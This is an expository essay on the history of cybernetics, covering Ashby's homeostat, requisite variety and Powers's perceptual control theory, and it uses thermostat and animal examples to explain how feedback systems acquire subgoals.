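His answer uses two feedback loops. The first is an ordinary loop that acts on the world. The second depends on a few essential variables, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for the animal to live. The second loop is idle while these variables stay within their limits. When one strays too far, the loop changes the first loop's connections at random until the variable stays within its limits again. Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, describes it as double feedback, in which one loop runs through the senses and muscles and the other runs from the essential variables to the settings that govern behavior.

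Suppose an electrician replaced the cold room's heater with a heat pump that can run in either direction, but connected it backward, so that x = d − u. The old rule, with its gain of 9, would then make a cold room colder. A gain of −9 would cancel the reversal, and the room would settle at 18 + d/10 as before. The second loop of an ultrastable controller would search for a gain that works. It would draw a new gain at random whenever the temperature left some wide band, and keep the first one that held the temperature inside the band.

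Ashby's example was an automatic pilot, which keeps an aircraft level by moving its ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, an ordinary automatic pilot turns every small roll into a bigger one, and keeps doing so "to the very end". An ultrastable pilot would do this only until the roll was large enough to set off random changes, and would level the plane once it found a suitable connection. Ashby thought a mechanic could safely connect such a pilot to the ailerons at random. That seems optimistic, because the plane would have to survive a roll of that size for every connection that failed.

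### The homeostat

In 1948 Ashby finished a machine built on this principle, the homeostat. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet that can swing to either side of a central position. Each unit sends a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the center through coils in all four units, including its own. The coils push the magnets, so every magnet's position affects every other's. Depending on how the units are connected, the magnets either return to the center and resist being moved away or swing outward faster and faster.

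Each unit has a 25-position switch that sets the strength and direction of its incoming currents. Ashby took the values for these positions from a published table of random numbers, and the four switches together give 390,625 combinations. When a unit's magnet swings about 45 degrees from the center, a relay closes, and the unit's switch steps to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back.

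The simplest test used a single unit connected to itself. Ashby reversed the connection, the magnet moved away from the center, and the first new switch position happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before the fourth worked.

With two units, Ashby could see one reversal compensate for another. He set the effect of the first magnet on the second by hand, and a switch set the effect of the second on the first. For the pair to be stable, a push has to come back around the loop in the opposite direction, so exactly one of the two effects must reverse direction. At the start, moving the second magnet up sent the first one up. Ashby then reversed the effect he controlled by hand, and the magnets swung out of bounds. The switch moved to a position where moving the second magnet up sent the first one down, and the pair was stable again.

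Hershberger's chicks faced a reversed loop too, and many of them were still driving their food away after ten days. The homeostat's problem was much easier, since a fair share of its switch positions would work. But the chicks show that animals don't rewire every loop that fails them. People sometimes can. Ashby mentions students learning to use a microscope, who have to push the slide to the right to bring in an object from the right of the view. They are clumsy at first but coordinated after a few days.

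Ashby also tried complications he thought of only after the machine was finished. In one test he connected three units, waited until they were stable, and joined two of the magnets with a light glass fiber so that they could move only together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a combination that was stable with the fiber in place. When he removed the fiber, the system became unstable again. He wrote that the new settings had in effect taken notice of the fiber and used it.

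### What the homeostat knows about the fiber

The settings that worked with the fiber are a means the machine found by trial. Ashby supplied the switches, the random values and the limit at which the relay closes, but nobody chose among the combinations, and he could not have built in a response to a fiber he had not yet thought of. His next book, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), analyzes the relay as a tap that lets random numbers flow into the machine's wiring while a magnet is out of bounds and shuts off when the magnets settle. Ashby disliked the phrase "trial and error" for this process and preferred "hunt and stick".

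At the end of a search, the machine holds four switch positions. Picking one combination out of 390,625 takes about 18.6 bits of information, none of which concerns why the combination works. The positions do carry information about the world. In the two-unit test, someone who could see only the switch could work out which way Ashby had set the other connection. Conant and Ashby would argue in 1970 that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. But the homeostat can't use the information in its switch positions to work anything out. Lifting the fiber was a link-cutting test, and the machine kept the settings that depended on it afterward. By design, only a magnet swinging too far could start a new search.

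The machine also did nothing to keep the fiber in place, although its stability depended on the fiber. Keeping the fiber in place was therefore not a subgoal of the homeostat, which pursued only the central position of its magnets. Its switches stayed where they were without any effort by the machine, and it had no way of returning them if somebody moved them. Random rewiring could produce a pursued state if one of the available settings switched on another feedback loop or changed that loop's target, as when the switch-flipping controller turned on a boiler and kept it hot. Perceptual control theory later emphasized this possibility, calling it reorganization.

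Another test came closer to self-protection. Ashby repeatedly moved one magnet, and a switch set how strongly this movement affected a second magnet. Whenever the second magnet swung past its limit, the switch moved to a new setting. After the fourth change, the connection was too weak to push the second magnet past its limit, so the switch stayed there. The second unit had become shielded from the first by trial, without any information about the outside influence or the value of being shielded, though an observer might say it had learned to shield itself.

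This works only against influences that do gradual damage. Ashby imagined connecting the homeostat to a relay that, at one particular position of the magnets, would release a powerful spring and drag them permanently off center. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position, because nothing goes wrong until the spring is released. He compared this to a cat stalking its prey. The cat keeps the landscape looking peaceful for as long as it can, so the prey has no small error to correct before the attack.

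Ashby thought that living things use ultrastability to learn. One of his examples was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When a cloud of fine particles reaches it, it bends away, then reverses the current of water at its mouth, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off. But the reactions usually come in that order, which suggests that evolution fixed them in advance. The psychologist O. H. Mowrer's experiment with a rat is better evidence. The rat received shocks through the floor of its box until it pressed a pedal. At first it jumped, squealed, bit the floor and thrashed about until it happened to hit the pedal, but after about ten trials it usually went straight there. Random rewiring that stopped when the pain did could produce this, but so could learning that the pedal stops the shocks. Adams and Dickinson's later devaluation experiment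 shows that rats do learn links of that kind, and a homeostat would fail it because it stores none.

### The cost of blind search

This kind of search can try only the settings the machine has, and it stops at the first one that works, however poor. Ashby noticed that occasional knocks partly make up for this. If a setting lets the magnets rest near their limits, a knock will push them past those limits and restart the search, while a setting that keeps them well inside will survive the same knock. A machine exposed to small random disturbances therefore tends to end up with sturdier settings than the first it found. But the homeostat keeps no record of earlier settings, so after it adapts to a second situation, readapting to the first takes as long as if it had never adapted to it.

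The more serious problem is how long the search takes. Ashby supposed that each setting has one chance in ten of being stable in any one environment, and that an average search for one environment takes a second. If the chances are independent, a setting has one chance in 10 to the power N of being stable in all of N environments. The average search then takes about a minute and a half for three environments and 3.2 billion centuries for twenty.

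A system takes far longer to meet its conditions if it must meet them all at once. Ashby considered a system of a thousand variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any second. If all thousand must succeed in the same second, the average wait is 2 to the power 1,000 seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If they try one at a time and each stays stable once it succeeds, the average wait is 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. (Ashby printed eight minutes, apparently because he multiplied by a half where his formula divides by it.) If they all try at the same time and each stays stable once it succeeds, about half of the remaining variables succeed each second, and after ten seconds only about one is still unstable.

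The 1956 book adds a faster method. Finding one particular atom in the visible universe by checking a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number would not fit across the page. Someone who could ask which half of the universe contains the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, would finish in just over four minutes at one question a second. This method requires answers about whole groups of possibilities, but the homeostat's relay signals only that the present combination has failed.

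These numbers matter for instrumental subgoals because many useful means do nothing until they are complete. Suppose the reserve boiler in the cellar warms the room only when several switches are all in the right positions, and each combination takes an hour to test. With three switches, a random search takes eight hours on average. With ten it takes 1,024 hours, or about six weeks, and with twenty about 120 years. A controller with information about what each switch does could set all twenty at once. If each correct switch warmed the room a little, the blind controller could keep its gains and would need only a day or two to set all twenty. Blind search can therefore find long chains of means when each link reduces the error by itself. Fetching a key to a cupboard that contains a tool is a different kind of chain, because the key doesn't help until the cupboard is open.

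### Robots that look for light

Ashby had speculated about a homeostat on wheels, with its limits set so that it would seek out bright places. Battle built one and described it in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (2015). The robot had four light sensors and two motors, with each motor controlled by one homeostat unit. Battle cut the direct connections between the units, so that one could affect the other only by moving the robot. Every three seconds the controller checked whether the light had fallen too low or a motor had run to its limit, and if so it drew new connection strengths at random. Battle counted a set of connections as stable if it lasted a minute.

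In one of the stable solutions, the robot drove backward around the lamp, completing a lap about every 6.7 seconds, though nobody had programmed it to orbit or to reverse. Many of the other solutions just made the robot spin on the spot. Battle calls these degenerate, but they meet the requirement as well as the orbit does, because staying in place is an easy way to keep the light from changing.

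Battle also had to build in two routines for when the search failed. When the robot strayed too far from the lamp, one routine returned it to a preset distance and direction. When it hit the lamp, the other backed it away for a second. Each routine also gave the robot a new set of random connections. The robot found one means, the orbit, by trial, but it relied on built-in means to stay where trials could succeed.

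In an earlier robot, from an experiment in 2000 that Di Paolo describes, each artificial neuron altered its own connections when its activity was too high or too low. An evolutionary process had selected robots that approached lights with normal vision while their neurons' activity stayed within bounds. When Di Paolo swapped the left and right sensors, the activity went out of bounds, the connections began to change, and the robot eventually approached lights again. The trigger for these changes depended only on neural activity. It could restore the approach to light presumably because evolution had linked that behavior to activity within bounds, and this built-in link guided the search for a new way to reach the light.

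The same issue arises with the variables that Ashby called essential. Di Paolo asks how a variable can be essential if the animal survives when it leaves its bounds. Ashby's partial answer was that the limits that trigger rewiring must lie inside the limits that kill. The trigger is then only a warning of danger, and he acknowledged that the system may pursue the wrong goal if the trigger is badly placed. Animals spit out strychnine because it is intensely bitter, for example, but they have no such defense against a poison without taste or smell.

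### Eight kinds of weather and two responses

Even a perfect search is limited to the settings available. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby worked out how much any regulator can achieve with the responses it has. Suppose the weather would leave a room between one and eight degrees too cold, in whole degrees, and the heater can either stay off or add four degrees. The best rule is to leave the heater off when the room would be one to four degrees too cold and turn it on when the room would be five to eight degrees too cold.

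| Degrees too cold without heating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees the heater adds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Degrees too cold in the end | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Eight disturbances have become four outcomes, the fewest possible with two heater settings. At any one setting, the eight kinds of weather give eight different temperatures. Each temperature can therefore result from at most one kind of weather with the heater off and one with it on, so eight kinds of weather must produce at least four temperatures. A heater with four settings could reduce the outcomes to two temperatures, and one with eight settings could hold the room at a single temperature.

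In general, if there are r disturbances and c responses, and different disturbances always give different outcomes under the same response, then at least r/c outcomes remain. Ashby named this the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction, so three bits of disturbance minus one bit of response leaves at least two bits of outcome. The law concerns what can be arranged in a table and assumes nothing about machinery, so no invention will get around it. The notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls it a very simple theorem with "truly profound consequences".

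If thicker walls insulate the room enough to make the eight kinds of weather indistinguishable in pairs, each temperature can come up twice at each heater setting, and the same two responses can limit the outcomes to two. The web page *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes a separate term for this kind of buffering. A tortoise's shell protects it passively in the same way, whereas a fencer without armor has to parry every thrust.

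The law assumes that the regulator has information about the disturbance before it responds. A thermostat receives information about the weather only through the room's temperature, and Ashby pointed out that the better it holds the temperature steady, the less information it receives. It therefore has to allow small errors to prevent large ones.

### When a regulator gets more responses

The law implies that a regulator with too few responses would do better with more, but not that it will acquire them. Ashby listed what could be done when a regulator is too weak for its surroundings. One could accept lower standards, discover that the disturbances are less varied than they seem, or increase the regulator's capacity. He wrote that this last method "must obviously never be forgotten" but did not discuss it in detail.

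Combining his two ideas shows when a regulator would increase its own capacity. Suppose the only tolerable temperatures are one and two degrees too cold. With the heater either off or adding four degrees, there are 256 possible rules for matching settings to weather, and by the law of requisite variety they all fail. An ultrastable controller that redraws its rule after each failure would keep redrawing it forever. An integral controller in the same position would wind up, meaning that its accumulated error would keep growing.

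If the controller gains a second heater that adds two degrees, and that heater's switch also changes at random, the possible responses are 0, 2, 4 and 6 degrees. This gives 65,536 rules for the eight kinds of weather. Exactly one of them works, and it uses the second heater in four kinds of weather. If the controller redraws the whole rule after each failure, it finds this one after 65,536 attempts on average. If it redraws only the response to the weather in which it just failed, it needs about four attempts for each kind of weather, or 32 in all. Either way, it ends up using the second heater because it helps, without any information that it needed more capacity.

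This can happen only if the shortage produces a persistent error and the search can vary whatever would relieve the shortage. If the controller had tolerated temperatures up to four degrees too cold, the search could have stopped before the second heater came into use. If nobody had connected that heater to a switch, the controller would have stayed short of capacity however long it searched.

The second heater was already in the room, but the same reasoning applies to things a system has to obtain. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby describes someone whose apparatus suffers hundreds of voltage fluctuations a second, far too many to correct by hand. A manufacturer's catalogue lists a television set, a voltage stabilizer and a frequency changer. By choosing one item out of three, the owner gets a device that makes all those corrections automatically. Ashby assumed that the owner knows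 which item to pick, but a mechanism that bought the items in random order and stopped when the voltage settled would also end up with the stabilizer, after two purchases on average. It would have acquired a great deal of capacity without representing capacity at all. Ashby acknowledged that the manufacturer's engineers did the difficult part, and he compared such amplification to a boy who can lift heavy weights because his father lifts them for him.

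The blind buyer would not order a second stabilizer as a spare, because it stops searching once the trouble stops. If the fluctuations later became too strong for the first device, the buyer would start ordering again. Its capacity would rise roughly to match the worst disturbance it had met, and any surplus would be accidental.

Ashby noted that many animals, by contrast, have an instinct for play or curiosity that exposes them to more variety than they immediately need. He attributed this instinct to natural selection, since the information an animal gains can help it block later threats. Unlike the homeostat, selection does not stop at the first adequate design. Animals vary in their capacity to regulate, and better regulators are more likely to survive. A young animal can therefore inherit a drive to gather information before it is in trouble, without having to inherit an understanding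 of why that is useful.

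## 1960 onward: perceptual control theory and loops that set each other's targets

A drive such as curiosity has to steer the many smaller loops that move an animal's eyes and legs. In the 1950s, at a Veterans Administration hospital in Chicago, the physicist and engineer William Powers, the physicist Robert Clark and the clinical psychologist Robert McFarland developed a theory of how it might do so. In their theory, feedback loops sit in layers, and each layer acts by setting the targets of the layer below. They published the theory in 1960 as a two-part article, which Powers reprinted in *Living Control Systems*. Powers expanded the theory in a 1973 book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, and it became known as perceptual control theory.

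### What a loop controls

Powers and colleagues describe a single loop by following a signal around it. A sensor turns some quantity q in the environment into a perceptual signal p. The loop subtracts p from a reference signal r to get the error e. The error drives an output o, which combines with a disturbance d to produce q again. In the simplest version, the equations are:

- p = aq
- e = r − p
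- o = be
- q = co + d

Substituting each equation into the next gives p = G(r − p) + ad, where G = abc is the loop gain. Solving for p gives

p = Gr/(1 + G) + ad/(1 + G).

When G is large, the first term is almost r and the second is almost zero, so the reference signal determines the perception and disturbances hardly matter. For the heater with a gain of 9, a and c are 1, b is 9 and r is 20, which gives 18 + d/10 as before. If the output has no effect on the environment, c is zero and the disturbance alone determines the perception.

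The loop holds the sensor's reading, p, steady, and it holds the measured quantity, q, steady only if the sensor is accurate. If someone hangs the thermostat over a lamp that makes it read three degrees too warm, a heater with integral action will keep the reading at 20 degrees and the room at 17. Powers thought that all behavior works this way, and that people vary their actions to control their perceptions.

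In a computer demonstration by Powers and colleagues, the participant uses a mouse to move a white dot around the edge of a red square. The program then shows the path of the mouse, which was an almost perfect circle. People don't notice this while they are tracing, and even after they learn it, they still feel that they are moving the mouse in a square.

### Hot water for a cold room

The idea of layers came from a puzzle about reflexes. A spinal reflex resists changes in a muscle's length, so it should resist whenever the brain tries to move a limb. Powers and colleagues proposed that the brain changes the reflex's reference signal, and the reflex itself then produces the movement. This is simpler than having the brain overpower the reflex, or switch it off before each movement and on again afterward. The 1960 article describes the output of a second-layer loop as "not a muscular force,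 but a goal".

Heating systems can work in the same way. Suppose a room has radiators fed with water at y degrees, and its temperature is x = 0.4y + d, where d now covers the weather and everything else that affects the room. A lower loop burns gas to hold the water at a target temperature. An upper loop compares the room's temperature with a target of 20 degrees. It raises the water target by five degrees an hour for every degree the room is too cold, and lowers it at the same rate when the room is too warm. For simplicity, suppose the water and the room respond instantly.

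When d is −4, the upper loop stops adjusting the target at 60, because 0.4 × 60 − 4 = 20. If worse weather then lowers d to −8, the room drops to 16 and the target starts to climb. The error shrinks to about a seventh of its size every hour, from 4 degrees to 0.54 and then to 0.07, and the target settles at 70. Nobody entered 60 or 70 into the controller, and the controller doesn't store the 0.4.

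Hot water is an instrumental subgoal in this system. The lower loop keeps the water at its target temperature despite interference, so if someone pours cold water into the tank, the burner comes on. The target also changes with the upper loop's output. But neither loop holds the information that hot water warms rooms. The subgoal exists because the loops are wired so that a larger output from the upper loop raises the lower loop's target.

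If someone turns the thermostat down to 15 while d is −4, the water target falls to 47.5. So layered loops reduce the target for a means when the target for the outcome falls. If illness had reduced the target for sucrose pellets to zero in one of Adams and Dickinson's rats, a pellet loop wired to a lever-pressing loop would have stopped producing presses without the rat having to press the lever and learn from the result. Passing their devaluation test is therefore weaker evidence for a model than it first seems. The wire links pressing to pellets, but new information about the lever can't change that link.

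### Closing the valve

The link-cutting test gives a different result. Suppose someone closes the radiator valve partway, so that each degree of water temperature warms the room by 0.3 degrees instead of 0.4. With d at −4, the upper loop raises the water target to 80 and the room returns to 20. A sensible planner would do the same, since the water must now be hotter to warm the room as much.

Rats respond to a weaker link in much the same way. Powers and colleagues cite experiments in which rats got all their food by pressing a lever. The rats kept eating 20 to 25 grams a day as the number of presses required per gram rose from 20 to 1,000, so their daily presses rose from about 400 or 500 to more than 20,000. A simple theory of reinforcement, in which rewards strengthen whatever behavior produced them, would predict less pressing as each press yielded less food.

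If someone closes the valve completely, hot water no longer warms the room. The room cools toward −4, where the error is 24 degrees and the upper loop raises the water target by 120 degrees every hour. The lower loop follows until the boiler can heat no further. In the single heater, windup only increased a number inside the controller, but here it fills a tank with dangerously hot water. The overtrained mice in the earlier link-cutting experiment kept pressing a lever that no longer helped them, whereas this system heats the water even more than it did when hot water still warmed the room.

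Reversing the link is even worse. Suppose someone connects the hot pipes to an absorption chiller, a machine that uses heat to cool air, so that each extra degree of water temperature cools the room by 0.4 degrees. The error then multiplies by about seven every hour instead of shrinking to a seventh. A room that starts one degree too cold is more than seven degrees too cold an hour later, and the boiler is approaching its limit.

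Demands can also grow without limit when two upper loops share a lower one. Suppose the valve is open again, one room needs water at 60 and another needs it at 70, and the boiler aims for the average of their demands. At 65, the first room is two degrees too warm and the second is two degrees too cold. The first room's loop lowers its demand by ten degrees an hour while the second's raises its demand by ten, so the average stays at 65 and the demands keep moving apart. Powers and colleagues think that similar conflicts between a person's own goals are a major cause of psychological distress.

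### Purposes inside the system

For Powers, a reference signal is a purpose. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* had defined purpose by what an outside observer can see, but Powers locates it in a signal inside the system. That signal can exist before the system reaches its goal, or even if it never does. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a book chapter defending the theory, points out that people can turn a thermostat's dial but can't directly set another person's goals. If a passenger asks a taxi driver to slow down, the driver may decide to speed up instead.

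The chapter's fever example closely resembles the one about water temperature. During an infection, the body raises its temperature target, and someone who is already warmer than usual shivers and asks for blankets. The higher temperature helps the immune system. An infected desert iguana can't warm itself from within, so it moves closer to a lamp. In both cases, the body pursues a temperature that serves its health, but the temperature loop needs only the new target, not the reason for it.

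The same chapter treats ordinary plans as layers of targets. Mary lives in San Francisco and learns that her son is in a New York hospital. To go on seeing herself as a good mother, she has to visit him, so she needs a plane ticket, and to get one she has to phone an airline. Each goal sets the target for the one below it, down to the tension in her arm muscles, so the reason for the phone call is the goal one layer up.

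In this theory, subgoals are represented as target values but not as means to a higher goal. Mary's brain contains a target for "ticket", set by a higher loop, but this arrangement doesn't require her to know that tickets get people onto planes. She does know this, since she could explain it to a child, so she must have more than this arrangement.

The upper loops in Powers's hierarchy also differ from the heating system's upper loop because they perceive combinations of the signals that the lower loops control. Suppose someone wants to press on a box with a certain total force, and a lower loop controls the force of each hand. Raising the target for either hand increases the perceived total, which is the sum of the two forces. Nothing outside the body can break that link, whereas closing a valve can stop hot water from warming a room. Many subgoals in the hierarchy are likewise parts of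 a whole, and a system can pursue them without any information about causes in the world.

Powers and colleagues tentatively propose eleven layers for humans, from the intensity of a sensation through configurations, relationships and sequences to principles and "system concepts" such as physics or the self.

### Stored plans

Also in 1960, George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed another theory of layered goals in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. In their theory, people act on Plans, which resemble computer programs. The basic unit of a Plan tests for a mismatch, operates to reduce it, tests again and exits when the mismatch is gone. To hammer in a nail, a person tests whether the head sticks up and, if it does, hammers and tests again. The hammering consists of two smaller units, one for lifting the hammer and one for striking.

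These units use feedback too, so the two theories have more in common than their followers sometimes suggest. The theories differ in what the system stores. A Plan for the cold room might list the steps: heat the water to 60, wait an hour, check the room, and add five degrees if it is still cold. The system would follow those steps in order, while Powers's loops all run at once and store no list of steps.

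A stored Plan also lists "heat the water" as a step in "warm the room", in a form that the system could read, copy or edit. In Miller, Galanter and Pribram's account, people also have an Image, which is everything they know about themselves and the world, and they can use it to make and revise their Plans. Someone whose Image included the closed valve could delete the step about heating the water. The nesting alone would not be enough for this, because it records that heating the water is part of warming the room but not how it helps.

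Powers's hierarchy includes programs as one of its upper layers, but in his theory a person controls the perception that a program is under way. A stored Plan for the hand could have produced the mouse movements in the red-square demonstration only if it specified a circle. But a Plan that specified where the dot should go would fit the result as well as Powers's theory does.

### Finding out what a system controls

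The hammer could be serving several goals at once, and Scheffler had complained in 1959 that behavior fits too many goals for an observer to choose between them. The theory's answer is the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses which quantity a system controls, applies a disturbance, and works out how far the quantity would move if nothing opposed it. If the quantity moves that far, the guess was wrong. If it barely moves because the system's actions cancel the disturbance, the guess may be right, and the experimenter tries other kinds of disturbance to rule out quantities that merely vary with the controlled one.

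In one of Powers and colleagues' demonstrations, a ball on a screen drifts sideways, changes shape and tilts, all under separate random disturbances. A mouse affects all three equally. The participant silently chooses one aspect to hold steady for a minute, and the computer almost always identifies the choice. The chosen aspect hardly varies and has little correlation with anything, so the computer can't find it by looking for the aspect that best matches the mouse movements. Suppose each aspect is the mouse position plus its own disturbance. To hold the first one near zero, the participant has to move the mouse by the opposite of the first disturbance. The second aspect then equals the mouse position plus an unrelated disturbance of about the same size, so its correlation with the mouse is about 0.71.

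People are poor at this kind of inference without the test. In three studies reported in *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017), observers watched someone trying to control the position of a knot joining two rubber bands, and most failed to identify that aim.

The test can show that a system has a subgoal without showing whether the system has any information about what the subgoal is for. Cooling the boiler water would show that the heating system controls the water's temperature. Changing the weather would show that something else sets the target, and closing the valve would show that the system can't detect when hot water stops helping. An experimenter needs all three results, because a timer, a layered loop and a planner would all give the same first result.

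In Powers and colleagues' best-known example, researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker near some beavers, and the beavers piled mud on it. This suggests that beavers control the sound of running water, trying to keep it close to zero. But the beavers also failed a link-cutting test, because they muffled the loudspeaker even though doing so saved no water. A beaver that pursued silence only because it had information about leaks might have checked for a leak. The beavers seem to have a built-in means of stopping leaks that uses the sound as a marker for them.

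### How a new layer can arise

Evolution presumably produced the beaver's loop, and an installer wired the boiler to the thermostat. To explain how people acquire loops that neither evolution nor an engineer supplied, Powers, Clark and McFarland adopted Ashby's random rewiring in their 1960 article. They supposed that an inborn system compares basic bodily quantities with genetically fixed targets and randomly rewires the brain at a rate roughly proportional to the error. They called this process reorganization.

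Ashby's switches mostly changed the strength of existing connections. Reorganization can also turn unused nerve cells into a new loop whose output sets the targets of older loops, so it can create new subgoals.

To illustrate with the heating system, suppose the thermostat and boiler are joined only by a spare wire, which changes the water target by w degrees an hour for every degree that the room is too cold. A separate device draws a new w at random, positive or negative, whenever the room has been uncomfortable for a day. A negative w makes the room worse and leads to another draw. Any positive w works if the room responds at once, so the device takes two draws on average to find one. From then on, the system keeps the water at whatever temperature keeps the room comfortable. It has acquired a subgoal whose target rises and falls with the weather, although nothing in it has represented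 why hot water helps.

The device found only the sign and strength of the connection. An engineer provided the rest, including the boiler, the loop that controls the water, the wire and the rule for redrawing w. In Powers's theory, too, the brain must already have uncommitted nerve cells of the right types, and the errors that start reorganization must come from quantities the body already monitors. The 1960 article gives radiation damage as an example of a harm that may produce no such error, so an animal might never reorganize to avoid it.

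Closing the valve would start the device reorganizing again, which is an improvement on a fixed wire. But with the valve closed, every value of w fails equally, so the water target rises after some draws and falls after others. The device never settles on leaving the boiler off, although that would save fuel. Rats do better, since they stop pressing a lever when food no longer comes. Reorganization could explain this if another way of getting food worked, or if the effort of pressing also counted as an error.

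### Swimming at random toward food

A more basic problem with random rewiring is that it is slow. Powers admitted this. In *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back* (2009), an essay on the history of the idea, he recalled that for twenty years the theory had to assume that reorganization would somehow work.

The solution came from a book about the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which can't steer. The paper *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis* describes how it swims almost straight for about a second, then tumbles for a tenth of a second and swims off in a random direction. If the concentration of food is rising as it swims, it delays its next tumble. If runs toward food last two seconds, runs away from food last one, and the two are equally common, then every three seconds of swimming bring the bacterium one second's travel closer to food.

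Powers (2003) turned this into a computer task in *E-coli reorganization principle*. A dot moves across the screen, and pressing the space bar sends it in a new random direction. People soon learn to press again immediately when the dot is heading the wrong way and to wait when it is heading the right way. Powers reported that on average they reach a target at least half as fast as they would by steering straight for it.

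*Mind Readings* reprints two of Marken's papers on the subject, including one from 1989 with Powers that describes trial and error as "a control process". Marken's online version, *Selection of Consequences* (2014), adds two simulated players. The control model presses when the dot is going the wrong way, and it reaches the target. The reinforcement model presses more often after presses that turned out well. Because every press has a random result, the model has nothing to learn, and its dot wanders and hits the target only by accident.

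The comparison is a bit unfair to theories of reinforcement. A press made while the dot is heading directly away from the target can only improve its direction, and one made while it is heading directly toward the target can only worsen it. A learner that recorded the dot's direction at each press could therefore learn from its rewards when to press. The task does show that a system can reliably reach a goal through random changes if it can detect whether things are improving.

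To apply this method to reorganization, Powers let the connection strengths in a model drift steadily, each at its own speed, while the error was falling. When the error rose, the model drew new random speeds. In one model with two variables, this was 50 to 70 times as efficient as jumping to random settings, and Powers reported that the advantage grows with the number of variables.

His largest example was a simulated arm with 14 loops, one for each joint angle. The model had no information about the arm, and at first every loop affected every joint, which gave 196 connection strengths to adjust. By the end, most of the unwanted connections had disappeared and each loop could control its own joint without disturbing the others. The method worked whether each loop responded only to its own error or to the combined error of all the loops, though the first was slightly faster.

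This makes it much more plausible that complex skills could come from means found by trial, but the method needs errors that shrink gradually as the connections improve. The reserve boiler would provide no such guidance, because it doesn't warm the room until all its switches are right. Powers acknowledged that the method wouldn't work under all conceivable conditions and that its practical limits were unknown.

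The 2009 essay also suggests how reorganization might reach the loops that need to change. A loop's error disturbs the layer above only if the loop fails to repair itself. For example, if the body can't keep its blood sugar up from its own stores, the animal becomes hungry and looks for food in ways it has already learned. If those fail, the food-seeking loops reorganize until something works or the animal starves. An animal could therefore acquire a new way to feed itself without representing the connection between food and blood sugar.

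### When the link reverses

Experiments that reverse a link in a control loop show how quickly animals repair it. In the online task *Levels of Control*, a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor under a target while a disturbance pushes the cursor about. The effect of the mouse then reverses without warning. For about half a second, the person speeds the cursor away from the target, as a simple control model does. The person then reverses their hand movements and brings the cursor back, usually with a brief overshoot, while the model's cursor runs off the graph.

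The explanation given with the task is that a higher loop monitors how well the lower loop is controlling and reverses the lower loop's sign when control gets worse. A higher loop like this could correct the heating system with the absorption chiller by reversing the wire whenever the error kept growing. It would not help with the closed valve, because neither sign would reduce the error there.

A person might instead have a model of how the mouse moves the cursor and revise it when its predictions fail, which could also produce half a second of runaway followed by a correction. People need practice to recover this fast, and the instructions tell them that the reversal will happen, so they may be choosing between two mappings they already know. The result is good evidence that something above the tracking loop can change that loop, but it doesn't show whether the higher system has a model.

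Hershberger's chicks, whose food cup moved away twice as fast as they approached, mostly failed to make the same correction in ten days. One of them, Chick No. 3, found a way around the problem by using a piece of glittery tape that hung on the wall above the cup. The chick stood sideways with its head up, ignored the cup, stepped to its left until the tape was directly ahead, and only then lowered its head to eat. It succeeded on all but 6 of its last 60 trials. Whenever it stopped in the wrong place and looked down, it chased the cup away like the others.

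Hershberger concluded that the chicks had at best reorganized their task rather than themselves. Chick No. 3 left the reversed loop as it was and reached the food by controlling a different perception. Neither evolution nor the experimenter had supplied this means for the purpose, although the chick may have found it by trial and error. Hershberger took the experiment as support for Powers's view of behavior, and the runaway chases fit that view well. But the theory also allows the chicks to reorganize eventually and does not specify how long this should take, so their failure to do so in ten days could hardly have counted against it.

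### Imagining the result

The 1960 article also gave the upper loops a way to try out a goal without acting. In this version of the theory, every loop records its own past perceptions, and an upper loop sets a lower loop's target by selecting one of the lower loop's recordings. The lower loop then acts to reproduce that perception. A copy of the selected recording also goes straight back to the upper loop, as if the lower loop had already succeeded. Powers, Clark and McFarland called this path the imagination connection and used it to explain planning, remembering, dreams and hallucinations.

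The connection works for planning because the upper loop processes imagined signals the same way it processes real ones. Its method of adding forces then serves as a small world model. Someone about to press on the box could imagine 30 newtons from one hand and 50 from the other, and would perceive a total of 80 without touching it.

The model covers only what goes into the upper loop's perception. The upper loop in the heating system reads a thermometer on the wall, so it can't predict the room's temperature by imagining water at 60 degrees. To do that, its perception of warmth would have to include the relation x = 0.4y + d and an estimate of d. If it also included the valve's position, the loop could imagine hot water behind a closed valve, predict that the room would stay cold, and leave the boiler off. It would then be inferring a means from a model. Powers's theory allows for this,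 but adding more layers of feedback doesn't supply the necessary information about the valve and the radiators.

Something must also control when the upper loop receives imagined signals, or a hungry animal could satisfy itself by imagining a meal. The 1960 article suggests a mixing control that can shift between imagination and present experience, but it doesn't settle how this control works and invites suggestions.

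### An engineer's objections

Critics have often argued that feedback through the nerves is too slow to control skilled movement. Powers and colleagues answer with an experiment in which a person tracked a moving target for one minute, with an error of 10 percent of the target's range of movement. A feedback model with a delay of about 133 milliseconds matched the person's movements to within 3.6 percent of that range, and without the delay the mismatch rose to 6 percent. This shows that feedback with a realistic delay can track a moving target, but it is less relevant to movements as fast as the snake's strike.

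The control engineer Hans Blom raised harder problems in a debate with Powers (Blom, Powers and colleagues, 1993, *Closed Loop*). Blom noted that the fastest way to fly to Mars is to accelerate at full thrust until halfway, then turn the ship around and brake at full thrust. A loop that continually corrects small errors would be slower, and an athlete attempting a record high jump seems closer to the spaceship than to a thermostat. Powers replied that a control system can track a changing target as well as hold a constant one, so a jumper could control the feeling of acceleration until takeoff.

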